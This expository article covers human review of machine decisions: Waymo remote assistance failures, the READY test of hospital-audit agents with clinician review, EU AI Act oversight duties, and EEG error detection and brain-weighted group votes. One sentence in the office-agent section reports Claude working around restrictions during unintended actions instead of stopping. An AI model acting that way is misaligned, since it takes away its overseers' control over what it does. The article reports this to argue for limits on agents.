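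Waymo's letter to Senator Edward Markey (2026) describes the procedure:

1. The car encounters an ambiguous situation and sends a request, sometimes even when it could confidently proceed.
2. The system passes the request to an available worker with the right training.
3. The worker answers a question or suggests a path. The average time from request to answer is a matter of seconds.
4. The car checks the advice against current conditions and follows or rejects it.

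The car's software controls the steering and brakes throughout. It keeps working on the problem and usually finds an answer before the worker replies. In one example, a car waited to take a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it.

Companies differ in how much they leave to a remote worker. In the same set of letters, Aurora says its driverless trucks would make a safe maneuver, such as pulling off the freeway, if nobody answered. Tesla's remote workers can drive a car as a last resort, at up to 10 miles per hour.

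A car that can reject a remote worker's advice may still act on a wrong answer. In *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gives preliminary findings on an incident in Austin, Texas. On January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker replied "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally, and there was no crash.

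The car had stopped correctly, and calling in a person made the outcome worse. A car can reject a path that would hit a cyclist because its sensors detect the cyclist, but it's harder for it to reject a wrong answer about something its own software couldn't determine. A second worker might have caught the mistake, or the car could have been programmed to stay stopped whenever it detected signs of a stop arm, regardless of the worker's answer.

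Outsiders can't tell how common such mistakes are. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Markey's office, says all seven companies it questioned refused to disclose how often remote workers step in. Without that number and the workers' error rate, outsiders can't calculate how much the cars depend on people or how much the advice helps.

### A power cut in San Francisco

On December 20, 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It also reports that the power cut caused a spike in requests and a backlog, which delayed answers and added to the congestion.

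Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to California regulators that some signals failed as early as noon, but the cars had no notable problems for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above their usual level and answers slowed. Some cars waited at dark intersections until someone replied. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. The car eventually continued by itself after more than 96% of these stops, and people had to retrieve it after the others. Waymo says the total includes stops for ordinary traffic and other causes, so it isn't a count of unanswered requests.

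The San Francisco County Transportation Authority describes more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it appears to have confused the number of stops with the number of cars. In its account of a city hearing, it also reports that Waymo cars held up an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires.

The earlier formula for waiting times assumes that cases arrive independently, but these requests had a common cause. If 800 cars each need help 1% of the time and their problems are unrelated, about eight need help at once, and 17 workers would be enough more than 99% of the time. But if a power cut makes one car in five need help, 160 requests arrive at once. A company that set its staffing from ordinary days could not have predicted this surge from its averages.

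Some of the stalled robotaxis were also blocking others, so workers may have needed to free particular cars first, according to a commentary from Stanford CIS. A system that handles each request separately can't easily find the right order. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the event looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software.

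Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. The company can also mark an area as having a power cut, which gives the cars more context and reduces requests. This is probably a better remedy than hiring enough people to handle the largest possible surge. But it also means cars cross more dark intersections without confirmation, so Waymo needs to check how safely they do it. The company hasn't published how often workers' answers changed what a car did at these intersections, which would help show how useful the confirmations were.

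### Testing an office agent together with its reviewers

Office work is usually less urgent, so a company can let an AI agent finish a task and then decide whether a person should check it. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for testing the agent and the human review together. A company sets a target for the share of tasks that must end correctly, then uses the method to search for the cheapest review policy that meets it.

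The researchers tried this on audits of hospital records, using 16 AI systems and 750 cases. In one audit, the agent has to determine whether a patient in intensive care developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It must find the time of the scan, compare blood tests from before and after, apply the clinical standard and cite the evidence. It then gives a verdict and a confidence score. If the score is below the threshold, the case goes to a clinician.

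The researchers used half the cases to choose a threshold for each system, then applied it unchanged to the other half. The target was 76% correct, and a system qualified only if the lower end of a 95% confidence bound reached that target. Because a threshold could do well on the first half by luck, they picked thresholds that scored at least 81% there. Across all the targets they tried, this margin raised the share of policies that qualified from 46% to 95%.

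With c for coverage, a for the agent's accuracy on the cases it keeps, and h for the reviewers' accuracy on the rest, the share of correct results is:

c × a + (1 − c) × h

The researchers assumed that h was 90% rather than having clinicians review the cases. The last column shows how low h could fall before the system missed the target.

| System | Accuracy alone | AUROC | Cases sent to people | Correct with review | Lowest reviewer accuracy |
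|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.7% | 0.652 | 21.3% | 84.3% | 66.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 0.681 | 29.6% | 85.6% | 67.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 0.601 | 39.2% | 82.8% | 80.5% |
| Qwen-3.7-Plus | 66.4% | 0.711 | 61.9% | 87.4% | 75.2% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 0.652 | 10.9% | 76.2% | did not qualify |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 70.9% | 0.563 | 100% | 90.0% | 76.0% |

Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate alone, but GPT-5.4 needed about a third more human review. Sonnet 5's confidence scores were better at picking out its errors, so more of those errors went to reviewers. The formula gives an accuracy of about 84% for Sonnet 5 on the cases it handled without review, and about 78% for GPT-5.4. A company that compared only the two systems' overall accuracy would miss this difference in staffing costs.

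Results depended on how many answers shared the same confidence score, as well as on discrimination. Qwen-3.7-Plus had the best AUROC but sent 62% of its cases to people. Many of its answers had the same score, so the nearest available threshold sent more cases than the target required. Gemini-3.1-Pro used only five different scores and could meet the target only by sending every case to people.

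GLM-5.2 shows why the second stage is necessary. Its estimated result was 76.2%, just above the target, but the lower bound was only 72.5%. Even perfect reviewers would not have been enough, because they saw only one case in nine. To qualify, GLM-5.2 would have had to send them about 32% of cases.

A target of 76% still allows about one wrong audit in four. At a target of 85%, every system had to send more than 90% of its cases to people. This is partly because adding the five-point margin to the target gives 90%, the same accuracy the researchers assumed for the reviewers, so a less accurate machine could decide almost no cases. Better reviewers would make the higher target easier to reach, but real ones might do worse than 90% on deferred cases.

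Reviewing finished work also can't prevent mistakes by an agent that sends messages or changes files along the way. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that when Claude took unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, it had usually worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Companies therefore need limits on what an agent can do, as well as a rule for when it should ask a person.

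### What European law will require

*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, credit assessment and medical devices. The company that supplies a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
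- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard or reverse its output, or decide not to use the system;
- intervene or stop it safely.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the start of these duties. According to National Law Review, the date for stand-alone systems, including those used in employment, education and credit assessment, moved from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the original date was August 2, 2027, and Leaseurope gives the new one as August 2, 2028.

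Article 14 doesn't set a confidence threshold or specify how accurate the human overseers must be. A company could give its staff a stop button and training on automation bias without measuring whether they catch errors. *Automation bias in the AI Act* also argues that the law's focus on suppliers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A supplier can explain the risk, but the employer decides how many cases a reviewer must finish in an hour. A test like READY, with real reviewers, would be better evidence of whether oversight works than staff training records.

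### Comparing the three fields

Deferral is easier to run safely if people have time to review a case and someone can later check the answer. It also helps if failures are independent, meaning that one problem doesn't affect many cases at once and the reviewer doesn't tend to make the same mistakes as the machine.

| Condition | Breast screening | Driverless cars | Hospital record audits |
|---|---|---|---|
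| Time to review | Usually days | Often seconds | Usually hours or days |
| Checkable answer | Yes, but some take two years | Often, from video | Only if an expert repeats the audit |
| Independent failures | Mostly, unless software or equipment changes | No, when an event affects a whole area | Mostly, unless an agent misreads a common rule |

Having time lets the reviewer think and lets the organization recover from a surge. If too many mammograms need a second reading, the clinic can ask radiologists to work an extra day, and the women wait longer for their results. When too many driverless cars need advice, the wait itself causes harm because each stopped car can block other traffic, so a car needs a safe action that doesn't depend on an answer. Stopping is often safe for the car's passengers, but stopping in an intersection can block an approaching ambulance.

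The fields also differ in which errors people can find. A biopsy can quickly show that a suspicious mammogram was a false alarm, but a missed cancer may take two years to appear. MASAI could count interval cancers because it followed women in both groups, including those whom screening had cleared. In driving, a camera can show that a school bus had its stop arms out, if someone looks at the recording. In office work, a wrong audit may stay in the file unless the hospital pays clinicians to repeat a random sample of audits.

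Breast screening could fail the third condition even though one woman's cancer doesn't make the next woman's more likely. A new scanner or a software update could change the scores of every mammogram at a clinic, and a radiologist and the software may both miss the same faint tumor. An office agent that misinterprets the standard for kidney injury will repeat the mistake in every audit that uses that standard, probably with similar confidence each time. Chatrath and colleagues account for part of this problem by treating several cases from the same patient as related, so they count as less evidence than the same number from different patients. That doesn't help if the hospital later changes its record system, which they say would require running the agents and the test again.

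## Using brain signals to review uncertain cases and catch errors

Radiologists, remote workers and clinicians give their answers by speaking, typing or clicking. With EEG, a computer can instead record a person's brain activity and try to recognize their reaction to what they see. The person doesn't have to move, and may react even when the machine hasn't asked for help. However, a single reaction is hard to read reliably.

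### What EEG records

Electrodes on the scalp measure very small voltages hundreds of times a second. Each electrode picks up the combined activity of a huge number of brain cells, blurred by the skull, along with blinks, muscle tension and brain activity unrelated to the task. Barbera, Burger and colleagues (2025), in *On using AI for EEG-based BCI applications*, describe the recording as a noisy estimate of the underlying brain activity.

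Two brain responses are especially useful here. The P300 is a rise in voltage roughly 300 milliseconds after a person notices a rare target, such as one photograph of a hidden animal among many of empty forest. The error-related potential occurs when a person notices a mistake. *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration* (Achanccaray, Clodic and Roy, 2026) describes a dip about 80 milliseconds after someone makes an error in a choice task, followed by a larger rise between 200 and 500 milliseconds. When people learn of the error from feedback, the dip comes 200 to 300 milliseconds after the feedback.

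These responses are clear in an average of many trials but not in a single one. Suppose noticing an error adds 5 microvolts (millionths of a volt) at one electrode, while unrelated activity makes the readings vary with a standard deviation of 10 microvolts. A system that reads one trial and sets its cutoff halfway, at 2.5 microvolts, would be right only about 60% of the time. Averaging 100 trials would cut the standard deviation to 1 microvolt, and the same cutoff would be right more than 99% of the time. But a system judging one robot movement has only one trial.

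It can do better than 60% by combining several electrodes and moments in time. The program that does this is called a decoder. Salazar-Gomez, DelPreto and colleagues (2017), in *Correcting Robot Mistakes in Real Time Using EEG Signals*, trained one for each person who watched their robot:

1. Record 50 trials in which the researchers know whether the robot chose correctly.
2. Take the 800 milliseconds of EEG after each movement begins, filter it, and keep nine electrodes near the top of the head, where the error response is strongest.
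3. Turn each recording into 199 numbers. These describe how the electrodes vary together and whether the recording looks more like the average correct trial or the average incorrect one.
4. Fit a formula that converts the numbers into a score, and choose a cutoff above which the system assumes the person saw an error.

The trained decoder needed only 10 to 30 milliseconds to classify a new recording.

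A decoder that works for one person often works badly for another. Barbera and colleagues add that a new EEG device, different images or different surroundings can make it less accurate. Training on other people's recordings first may help. In *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested decoders that estimate whether a person likes an image. A model pretrained on a large collection of EEG was right 80.7% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a small network without pretraining. But Barbera and colleagues find little strong evidence that pretrained models work well with new people and settings.

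### Reviewing the images a vision model is unsure about

Yang and colleagues used the P300 to review images that a vision model had deferred. The model classified photographs by whether they contained a camouflaged object. Half of the 2,500 images did, and the researchers kept 250 for testing. The model classified one lightly altered version of each test image and five heavily altered ones, for example with different colors or with parts covered up. The more these predictions differed, the higher the model's uncertainty. The model kept the 200 images with the lowest uncertainty (80%), and the other 50 went to a person wearing an EEG cap.

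The person watched one image a second without pressing anything. A P300 depends on targets being rare, but many of the deferred images contained an object, so the researchers placed at least three images without objects between consecutive deferred images. A decoder was used to detect a P300 in the second after each deferred image appeared, and its output replaced the model's.

Eight people took part. The results are in balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on images with an object and accuracy on images without one.

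| System | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Vision model with ordinary training | 88.00% |
| Vision model with better training | 89.92% |
| Better training plus EEG review, average of eight people | 92.56% |

Of the full improvement of 4.56 percentage points, 1.92 points came from a training method that concentrated on uncertain images, and 2.64 points came from the EEG review. On 250 images, the EEG review's share is about seven fewer errors, and it took 50 reviews to achieve. If avoiding one error is worth eight reviews, as in the earlier example, the benefit barely outweighs the effort of reviewing.

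The average EEG decoder had a balanced accuracy of only 76.8%, well below the vision model's. It helped because it replaced only the answers the model was most likely to get wrong. On the images used to monitor training, the model's balanced accuracy was 53% for the fifth it was least sure of, which is close to guessing. The best share of images to defer depended on how well the decoder could read the person:

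| Participant | EEG decoder alone | 10% deferred | 20% deferred | 30% deferred | 40% deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85.4% | 92.6% | 94.6% | 95.6% | 94.4% |
| 4 | 83.2% | 91.5% | 92.7% | 93.4% | 93.2% |
| 7 | 70.6% | 91.8% | 91.0% | 90.0% | 88.1% |
| 1 | 63.7% | 91.5% | 91.5% | 90.5% | 88.2% |
| Average of all eight | 76.8% | 92.1% | 92.8% | 92.3% | 90.4% |

The paper gives two slightly different averages for 20%. The best result in the study was 95.6%, from participant 2 with 30% of the images deferred. With participants 1 and 7, deferring 40% made the system less accurate than the vision model alone. The decoder's mistakes count as the reviewer's here, so a person whose brain signals are hard to decode should get fewer cases. The researchers compared the four shares on the test images, so the figure for 20% may be slightly too high. On average, though, the system was more accurate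 than the vision model alone at every share they tried.

Yang and colleagues didn't compare EEG with a key press, so it isn't clear that EEG was better. With three extra images for every deferred one, each review took about four seconds, and all 50 took more than three minutes. A person could easily press a key in that time, and the computer wouldn't misread it. Showing the images faster would favor EEG, but Yang and colleagues note that camouflaged objects produce a weaker and later P300 than ordinary targets.

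People had trouble seeing the objects that the vision model missed, but they could easily tell when it reported an object that wasn't there. A human reviewer, with or without EEG, is therefore probably more useful for correcting this model's false detections than for finding the objects it missed.

### Stopping a robot that reaches for the wrong object

In the robot experiment, Salazar-Gomez and colleagues used a viewer's error-related potentials to detect and correct the robot's mistakes. A light showed the viewer which of two objects the robot should choose. The robot then moved its arm sideways to show its choice, which the researchers had programmed to be right 70% of the time. If the decoder detected an error-related potential, the robot switched to the other object and its screen showed an embarrassed face.

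The system worked in real time, but it wasn't accurate. The researchers reported results for four people who controlled the robot this way. Even when they reanalyzed the recordings afterward with more training data, the decoder was right on only 64% of trials. Because there were only two objects, the robot would have reached the right one on the same 64% of trials. A robot that ignored the viewer would have done better, at 70%. This may be partly because the researchers chose a cutoff that treated missed errors as worse than false alarms, since a missed error could injure someone.

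The decoder was much better at detecting when the robot had misread the viewer's brain signals. If the robot switched away from the right object, the viewer saw the mistake and produced a second response about twice as large as the original one. In trials where the robot had first chosen correctly, a decoder could identify these wrong switches with 87% accuracy. The robot could use the second response to switch back, but the researchers tested this only on recordings.

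Achanccaray and colleagues describe a later system in which the viewer could also correct the robot with a hand gesture, which sensors detected from muscle activity. The robot reached 97.3% of the correct targets. But the EEG decoder, tested on two people, was only about 54% accurate, so the robot's high success rate probably came mostly from the gestures.

More recent results vary widely. Across the 13 laboratory studies that Achanccaray and colleagues reviewed, average detection accuracy ranged from 54% to 87%. In *Real-Time Mobile Robot Obstacles Detection and Avoidance Through EEG Signals* (2025), Omer, Ferracuti and colleagues showed ten people short videos from the viewpoint of a robotic wheelchair, which hit an obstacle in 20% of them. The decoders' accuracy averaged 56% and ranged from 46% to 73%. Despite "real-time" in the title, the researchers calculated these figures from recordings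 after the sessions.

Implanted electrodes give a clearer signal than electrodes on the scalp. In *Closed-loop error damping in human BCI using pre-error motor cortex activity*, Gontier, Hockeimer and colleagues (2026) improved brain control of a computer cursor by slowing it in real time to 30% of its intended speed whenever a decoder detected an error. The participants had electrodes implanted in the part of the brain that controls movement, so this isn't strong evidence that the method would work with an EEG cap.

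### How many alarms are true

An alarm's usefulness depends on how often the machine is wrong as well as on the decoder. Suppose a decoder detects 80% of errors (its sensitivity) and stays silent for 80% of correct actions (its specificity). This would be a good result by the standards of the studies above. Over 1,000 actions, it would produce these alarms:

| Machine's error rate | Errors detected | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
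|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 16 of 20 | 196 | 8% |
| 5% | 40 of 50 | 190 | 17% |
| 30% | 240 of 300 | 140 | 63% |
| 40% | 320 of 400 | 120 | 73% |

If the machine has a 5% error rate, an action that sets off the alarm is still 83% likely to be right, so the machine shouldn't reverse it automatically. If it had two options and switched after every alarm, its accuracy would fall from 95% to 80%. With a 40% error rate, the same rule would raise accuracy from 60% to 80%.

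Laboratory studies can make alarms look more useful than they would be with a reliable machine. In most of the studies that Achanccaray and colleagues reviewed, researchers staged robot mistakes in 20% to 35% of trials.

A system could use the alarm only when the machine is unsure. In the original example of 10,000 cases, the machine was wrong on 40% of those with a confidence score of 60%, so nearly three in four alarms on those cases would be true. But a system that limited the alarm this way would miss the confident errors an alarm is meant to catch. For cases with a score of 98%, only 8% of alarms would be true.

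An engineer can also raise the decoder's cutoff to reduce false alarms. With a 5% error rate, if sensitivity stayed the same, raising specificity to about 96% would make half the alarms true. In practice, raising the cutoff also makes the decoder miss more errors.

False alarms do less harm if an alarm only prompts someone to take a closer look. If 5% of 1,000 actions are errors, 230 checks would find 40 of them, or about one for every six checks. That is worthwhile if an error is as bad as having to do eight reviews. But the calculation leaves out the time of the person who has to watch all 1,000 actions. An EEG alarm makes more sense when someone, such as the passenger in a robotic wheelchair, would be watching anyway.

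Even then, many viewers could press a stop button instead. The robot's decoder had to collect 800 milliseconds of EEG before deciding, so it wasn't obviously faster than pressing a button. The case for the alarm is strongest when viewers can't use a button or their hands are busy. *Interaction Bandwidths of Non-Invasive BCI for Interactive AI* proposes a more modest role for consumer EEG headsets, in which an AI system treats the signal as background information rather than a command.

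### Knowing when to look for a response

A decoder works best when it is given the exact moment the person might have noticed an error. Salazar-Gomez and colleagues attached a switch to the robot's arm so that the EEG system could detect the start of each movement, but most mistakes don't have such a clear starting point.

In *Continuous ErrP detections during multimodal human-robot interaction* (2022), a robot announced which tool it would choose, moved its arm and then pointed. The viewer might suspect a mistake during the movement but couldn't be sure until the robot pointed, about eight seconds after the announcement. The system therefore had to search several seconds of brain signals for an error response.

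Decoding brain signals during a conversation is harder still. In *Decoding Workload and Agreement From EEG During Spoken Dialogue With Conversational AI*, Mihić Zidar, Klug and colleagues (2026) trained a decoder to recognize whether people agreed with the movements of a cursor. It was right 67% of the time for one participant and 64% for the other. When the researchers ran it continuously while the participants talked with an AI, its output fluctuated throughout. It also fluctuated on the recordings used to train it, even between cursor movements, so they didn't measure its accuracy in conversation.

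Continuous checking also multiplies false alarms. If a decoder with 80% specificity made one independent check per second, it would raise about 12 false alarms a minute when nothing was wrong.

### Errors the viewer doesn't notice

If the viewer can't see that something is wrong, there is no error response to detect. *Evaluating robotic actions* describes an experiment in which people without medical training watched a robot practice surgery. They couldn't easily tell whether it was applying the right pressure, so the researchers lined the tissue with lights that stayed on when an action was poor. The lights helped participants judge the robot, but they may also have affected the brain responses, and there are usually no such lights when a robot makes a real mistake.

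The same applies to office work. If an agent copies the wrong blood test into a hospital record, a viewer will react only if they know which test it should have used, so they would have to check the record as carefully as they would without EEG. If the viewer is wrong in the same way as the agent, the EEG will not flag the error.

Even visible errors produce a weaker brain response when the viewer is distracted or bored. In one study that Achanccaray and colleagues describe, participants controlled a robot arm while doing mental arithmetic, and harder arithmetic reduced their response to the robot's unexpected stops. In another, some people became bored in the second half of a maze task, and their error responses shrank. Omer and colleagues also found signs of falling alertness in most participants by the end of the session.

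When the machine is usually right, the viewer has little to react to. If the decoder detects nothing for an hour, the machine may have made no mistakes, or the viewer may have stopped paying attention. A company could check by occasionally planting a harmless error, much as it might test human auditors. The decoder misses some errors anyway, so no response to one planted error would mean little, but no response to several would suggest that the viewer may not be paying attention.

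### Asking an image generator to try again

Zhang and colleagues used a similar signal in what they call a brain-in-the-loop system for generating images, intended for people who have difficulty speaking or typing. The user looks at an image while a decoder estimates the probability that they are satisfied with it. If the probability is below 50%, a language model rewrites the prompt and the system generates another image. This repeats until the decoder detects satisfaction or the system reaches a maximum number of attempts.

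Users were satisfied with 65% of the first images and 92% of the final ones from GPT-4o's image generator. With an older generator, Stable Diffusion XL, satisfaction rose from 3% to 28%. But the main results compare the final image only with the first one, not with an image made after the same number of rewritten prompts and new images without EEG, so the benefit of the brain signal is unknown.

Base rates matter here too. Suppose the decoder is right 80% of the time, both for images the user likes and for images they don't. If the user likes 65% of the images, they will like about 88% of those the decoder accepts. If the user likes only 3%, this falls to about 11%, and the system will often stop at an image the user doesn't want.

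The timing of the signal is another obstacle. To train and test the decoder, the researchers used two seconds of EEG that ended 0.3 seconds before the participant pressed a button to rate the image. The ten participants were healthy, but the system is meant to help people who can't press a button and so can't provide this timing. Zhang and colleagues would need to test the decoder without it, ideally with some of those users.

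### Using the response as a reward

A reward changes what the machine does in the future, unlike an alarm, which affects its current action. In reinforcement learning, a robot tries different actions and gradually favors those that earn more reward. If the only reward is for finishing a task, the robot may learn very slowly, because its early attempts almost never succeed. Error-related potentials could provide feedback during the task.

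This has worked in simple tasks with real people. In one game that Achanccaray and colleagues describe, a robot chose one of three objects and a person tried to guess which one from its gaze. The robot changed its behavior when a decoder detected that the person's guess was wrong. Correct guesses rose from 33% to between 70% and 90% within 10 to 40 trials. Some of the improvement probably came from the person, who was learning too.

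Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, tried a harder task in simulation. A robot arm with seven joints had to pick up an object and carry it past obstacles. At each step, its reward was:

total reward = task reward + α × (0.5 − p)

The task reward covers success and collisions. The decoder supplies p, the probability that a viewer would see the latest action as an error, and α sets how much this feedback counts. If the decoder has no idea, p is 0.5 and the feedback adds nothing. These are the success rates, with standard deviations:

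| Weight on brain feedback (α) | Mean success rate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| 0.3 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| 0.4 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.32 |

The best weight raised the mean success rate from 0.22 to 0.37, while the highest weight lowered it to 0.14. The standard deviations are close to the largest possible for success rates with these means, so the robot must have succeeded nearly every time in some tests and almost never in others. With results this variable, the differences between neighboring weights may well be due to chance.

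The decline at higher weights is plausible, though, because the decoder's errors become errors in the reward. Suppose the decoder reports p = 0.8 when it detects an error response and p = 0.2 when it doesn't. A good action earns 0.3 × α when decoded correctly. If the decoder is right 80% of the time, a good action earns 0.18 × α on average and a bad one loses the same amount. At 60% accuracy, the average shrinks to 0.06 × α. Random mistakes weaken the feedback without reversing it, so the robot can still learn over many attempts.

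Consistent mistakes are more harmful. If viewers are startled by every fast movement, the decoder may mark fast movements as errors even when they are the best choice. The robot will learn to avoid these movements, and further training will strengthen the habit. A higher α makes this worse because the feedback can outweigh the reward for completing the task.

Kim and colleagues suggest that too much weight on a noisy signal made their robot overcautious. At the highest weight, it had the fewest collisions on average but the lowest success rate, although the collision counts varied enormously. Studies of robots that learned what people's gestures meant provide more direct evidence that the decoder's quality matters. Achanccaray and colleagues report correlations of 0.87 to 0.97 between how well the decoder detected errors and how well the robot learned.

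Kim and colleagues trained the simulated arm with replayed EEG recordings from 12 people who had watched a different robot in an earlier experiment, so nobody watched the arm while it learned. They don't explain how they matched the recorded responses to the arm's actions. Without a match, the robot couldn't learn from the feedback which actions were mistakes. Even with a good match, the experiment can't show how a viewer would react to thousands of clumsy attempts by a robot still learning.

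*Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Kim, Shin and Lee, 2025) also used replayed EEG and reports a success rate of 0.39 late in training with brain feedback. The rate was zero when the robot was rewarded only for success and penalized for collisions, and 0.54 with a detailed, hand-designed reward. A thesis on the same work, *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (Kim, 2025), compared weights of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7 and found that the highest worked best, unlike in the previous experiment.

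The two experiments used different formulas. In the thesis, the brain feedback was 1 − p, which is never negative, and training was shorter. A weight that works for one robot may therefore be a poor choice for another. Kim suggests starting with a low weight and raising it as the robot improves. Before raising it, engineers could ask viewers to label a random sample of actions with a button, then check the decoder's output against those labels. They should check fast and slow movements separately, because a decoder that is accurate on average can still penalize one kind of good action.

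## Estimating a reviewer's confidence from the brain

A collaborative brain-computer interface uses brain signals to weight the votes of several people who judge the same case. Each person answers alone, usually by pressing a button. A decoder then uses their EEG, and often their response time, to estimate how likely that answer is to be right. The decoder doesn't have to work out the answer from the EEG, because the person has already given it.

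Reviewers can also say how confident they are, so EEG is worth using only if it is more accurate than stated confidence, adds information to it, or is available sooner.

### A three-person vote

Suppose three people glance at a photograph and say whether a wanted person is in it. Write d = −1 for "present", d = +1 for "absent" and w for the decoder's estimate that the answer is right. In the simplest method, the system adds up the weighted votes:

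w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + w₃d₃

If the total is negative, the group's answer is "present". Suppose the first person says "present" with a weight of 0.9, and the others say "absent" with weights of 0.4 and 0.3. The total is −0.9 + 0.4 + 0.3 = −0.2, so the group answers "present", even though the majority said "absent".

This formula doesn't make the best use of the estimates. With weights of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, the total would be +0.3 and the group would answer "absent". But suppose the estimates are accurate, people's mistakes are independent, and the wanted person is in half of the photographs. The chance that the person is present is then (0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4) / (0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6), or 80%.

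The best weight under these assumptions is ln(w / (1 − w)). It gives the first person 2.2 and the other two 0.4 each, so the group answers "present". Someone with an estimate of 50%, who is only guessing, gets no weight. However, this formula is riskier if the decoder is overconfident, because one person with an estimate of 99% could outvote eleven people with estimates of 60%. The simple formula may be safer with a poor decoder.

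### Faces in a crowd

In *Cyborg groups enhance face recognition in crowded environments*, Valeriani and Poli (2019) used the simple formula. Ten people each saw 288 images of crowded indoor scenes. Each image appeared for 0.3 seconds, and they said whether a particular person was in it. The decoder used EEG from one second before each response to half a second after it. The researchers also gave the images to a face-recognition algorithm.

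| Share of right answers | All images | Wanted person present | Wanted person absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average participant | 72.3% | 56.9% | 77.4% |
| Algorithm | 84.4% | 41.7% | 98.6% |

The wanted person was in a quarter of the images, so answering "absent" every time would have been right 75% of the time. The algorithm was more accurate than that, but it missed more than half of the wanted faces.

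The researchers then combined the recorded answers to simulate every possible group of participants. EEG weighting beat an ordinary majority vote at every group size they could test statistically, from two to nine. The median confidence estimate was 0.85 for right answers and 0.75 for wrong ones, so the estimates partly separated the two but were high for many wrong answers. With these typical weights, one person who is right can't outvote two who are wrong, so in small groups the weights probably help mostly by breaking ties.

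Adding the algorithm as an ordinary member with one vote helped small groups more than EEG weighting did. It raised the accuracy of pairs by more than 10 percentage points and of the largest groups by 2 to 3 points. EEG weighting did better only in groups of eight or nine. Using both, with the algorithm's vote weighted by its own confidence, was best for groups of three or more.

Neither method helps much when nearly everyone misses the same face. In 39% of the images that contained the wanted person, more than half of the participants missed that person.

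### Moving scenes

Bhattacharyya, Valeriani and colleagues tested the method on video in *Anytime collaborative brain–computer interfaces for enhancing perceptual group decision-making* (2021). In one experiment, ten people watched a simulated patrol down a dark corridor, where figures appeared in doorways for a quarter of a second. In the other, ten people watched a figure walk toward an outpost at night. Participants had to say whether each figure wore a helmet or a cap, and were right 80% of the time on the patrol and 86% at the outpost.

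Nobody told the system when a figure appeared. It compared video frames to find the moment, then used that to calculate the response time.

The most accurate groups used EEG, response time and stated confidence together. Adding EEG to the other two measures improved accuracy on the patrol for groups of two to eight people. At the outpost it helped less consistently, with significant gains for groups of two to five and seven. The figure there came into view gradually, which may have made the brain's response less distinct. Bhattacharyya and colleagues conclude that a system using response time alone would be a reasonable substitute for EEG, though slightly less accurate.

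Their system can also give a group answer as soon as the first person responds and update it every tenth of a second. For each person, it starts with a confidence estimate based on EEG and response time, then switches to one that includes their stated confidence once they report it. Accuracy usually leveled off before everyone had answered. With a simple majority vote, accuracy sometimes fell as more people answered, because the best participants were often the fastest.

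### When everyone gets the same wrong advice

Combining votes works best when people make different mistakes. If an AI gives everyone the same wrong advice, automation bias can lead them all to make the same mistake. *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2025) tested whether EEG could protect a team from these shared mistakes.

Seventeen people wore virtual-reality headsets that showed the view from a drone. As each object came into view, a marker appeared over it, red if the AI classified it as a target and blue if not. Participants knew the AI could be wrong. They had 2.5 seconds to press a button for "target" or "non-target" and then rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The main results come from trials in dim light, which made the task harder.

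Participants worked alone, and the researchers simulated the teams afterward from the recordings. In the EEG-only method, the decoder's own answers replaced the participants' button presses. This differs from the earlier studies, in which EEG only set the weight of each person's answer. The table shows the results for teams of eight:

| Method | Wrong cues | Right cues | All trials |
|---|---|---|---|
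| Majority vote | 42.6% | 99.0% | 89.4% |
| Votes weighted by stated confidence | 54.4% | about 98.6% | 91.1% |
| EEG only | 68.3% | about 96.1% | 91.4% |
| EEG and stated confidence | 63.2% | 99.6% | 93.3% |

(The approximate figures are calculated from the others, which imply that about 17% of cues were wrong.)

With wrong cues, the majority vote did worse than tossing a coin, and larger teams did worse than pairs. The EEG-only method was 25.7 points better than the majority vote. It was well below the 82.6% scored by the best individual in each team, though a real team might not know in advance who that person was.

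The figures for all trials are a better guide, because a working system wouldn't know which cues were wrong. If it did, it could just reverse them, since there are two possible answers, and it wouldn't need EEG. Across all trials, the EEG-only method was only 0.3 points better than stated confidence. Over 1,000 trials, it would make about 24 fewer errors on wrong cues but about 21 more on right ones.

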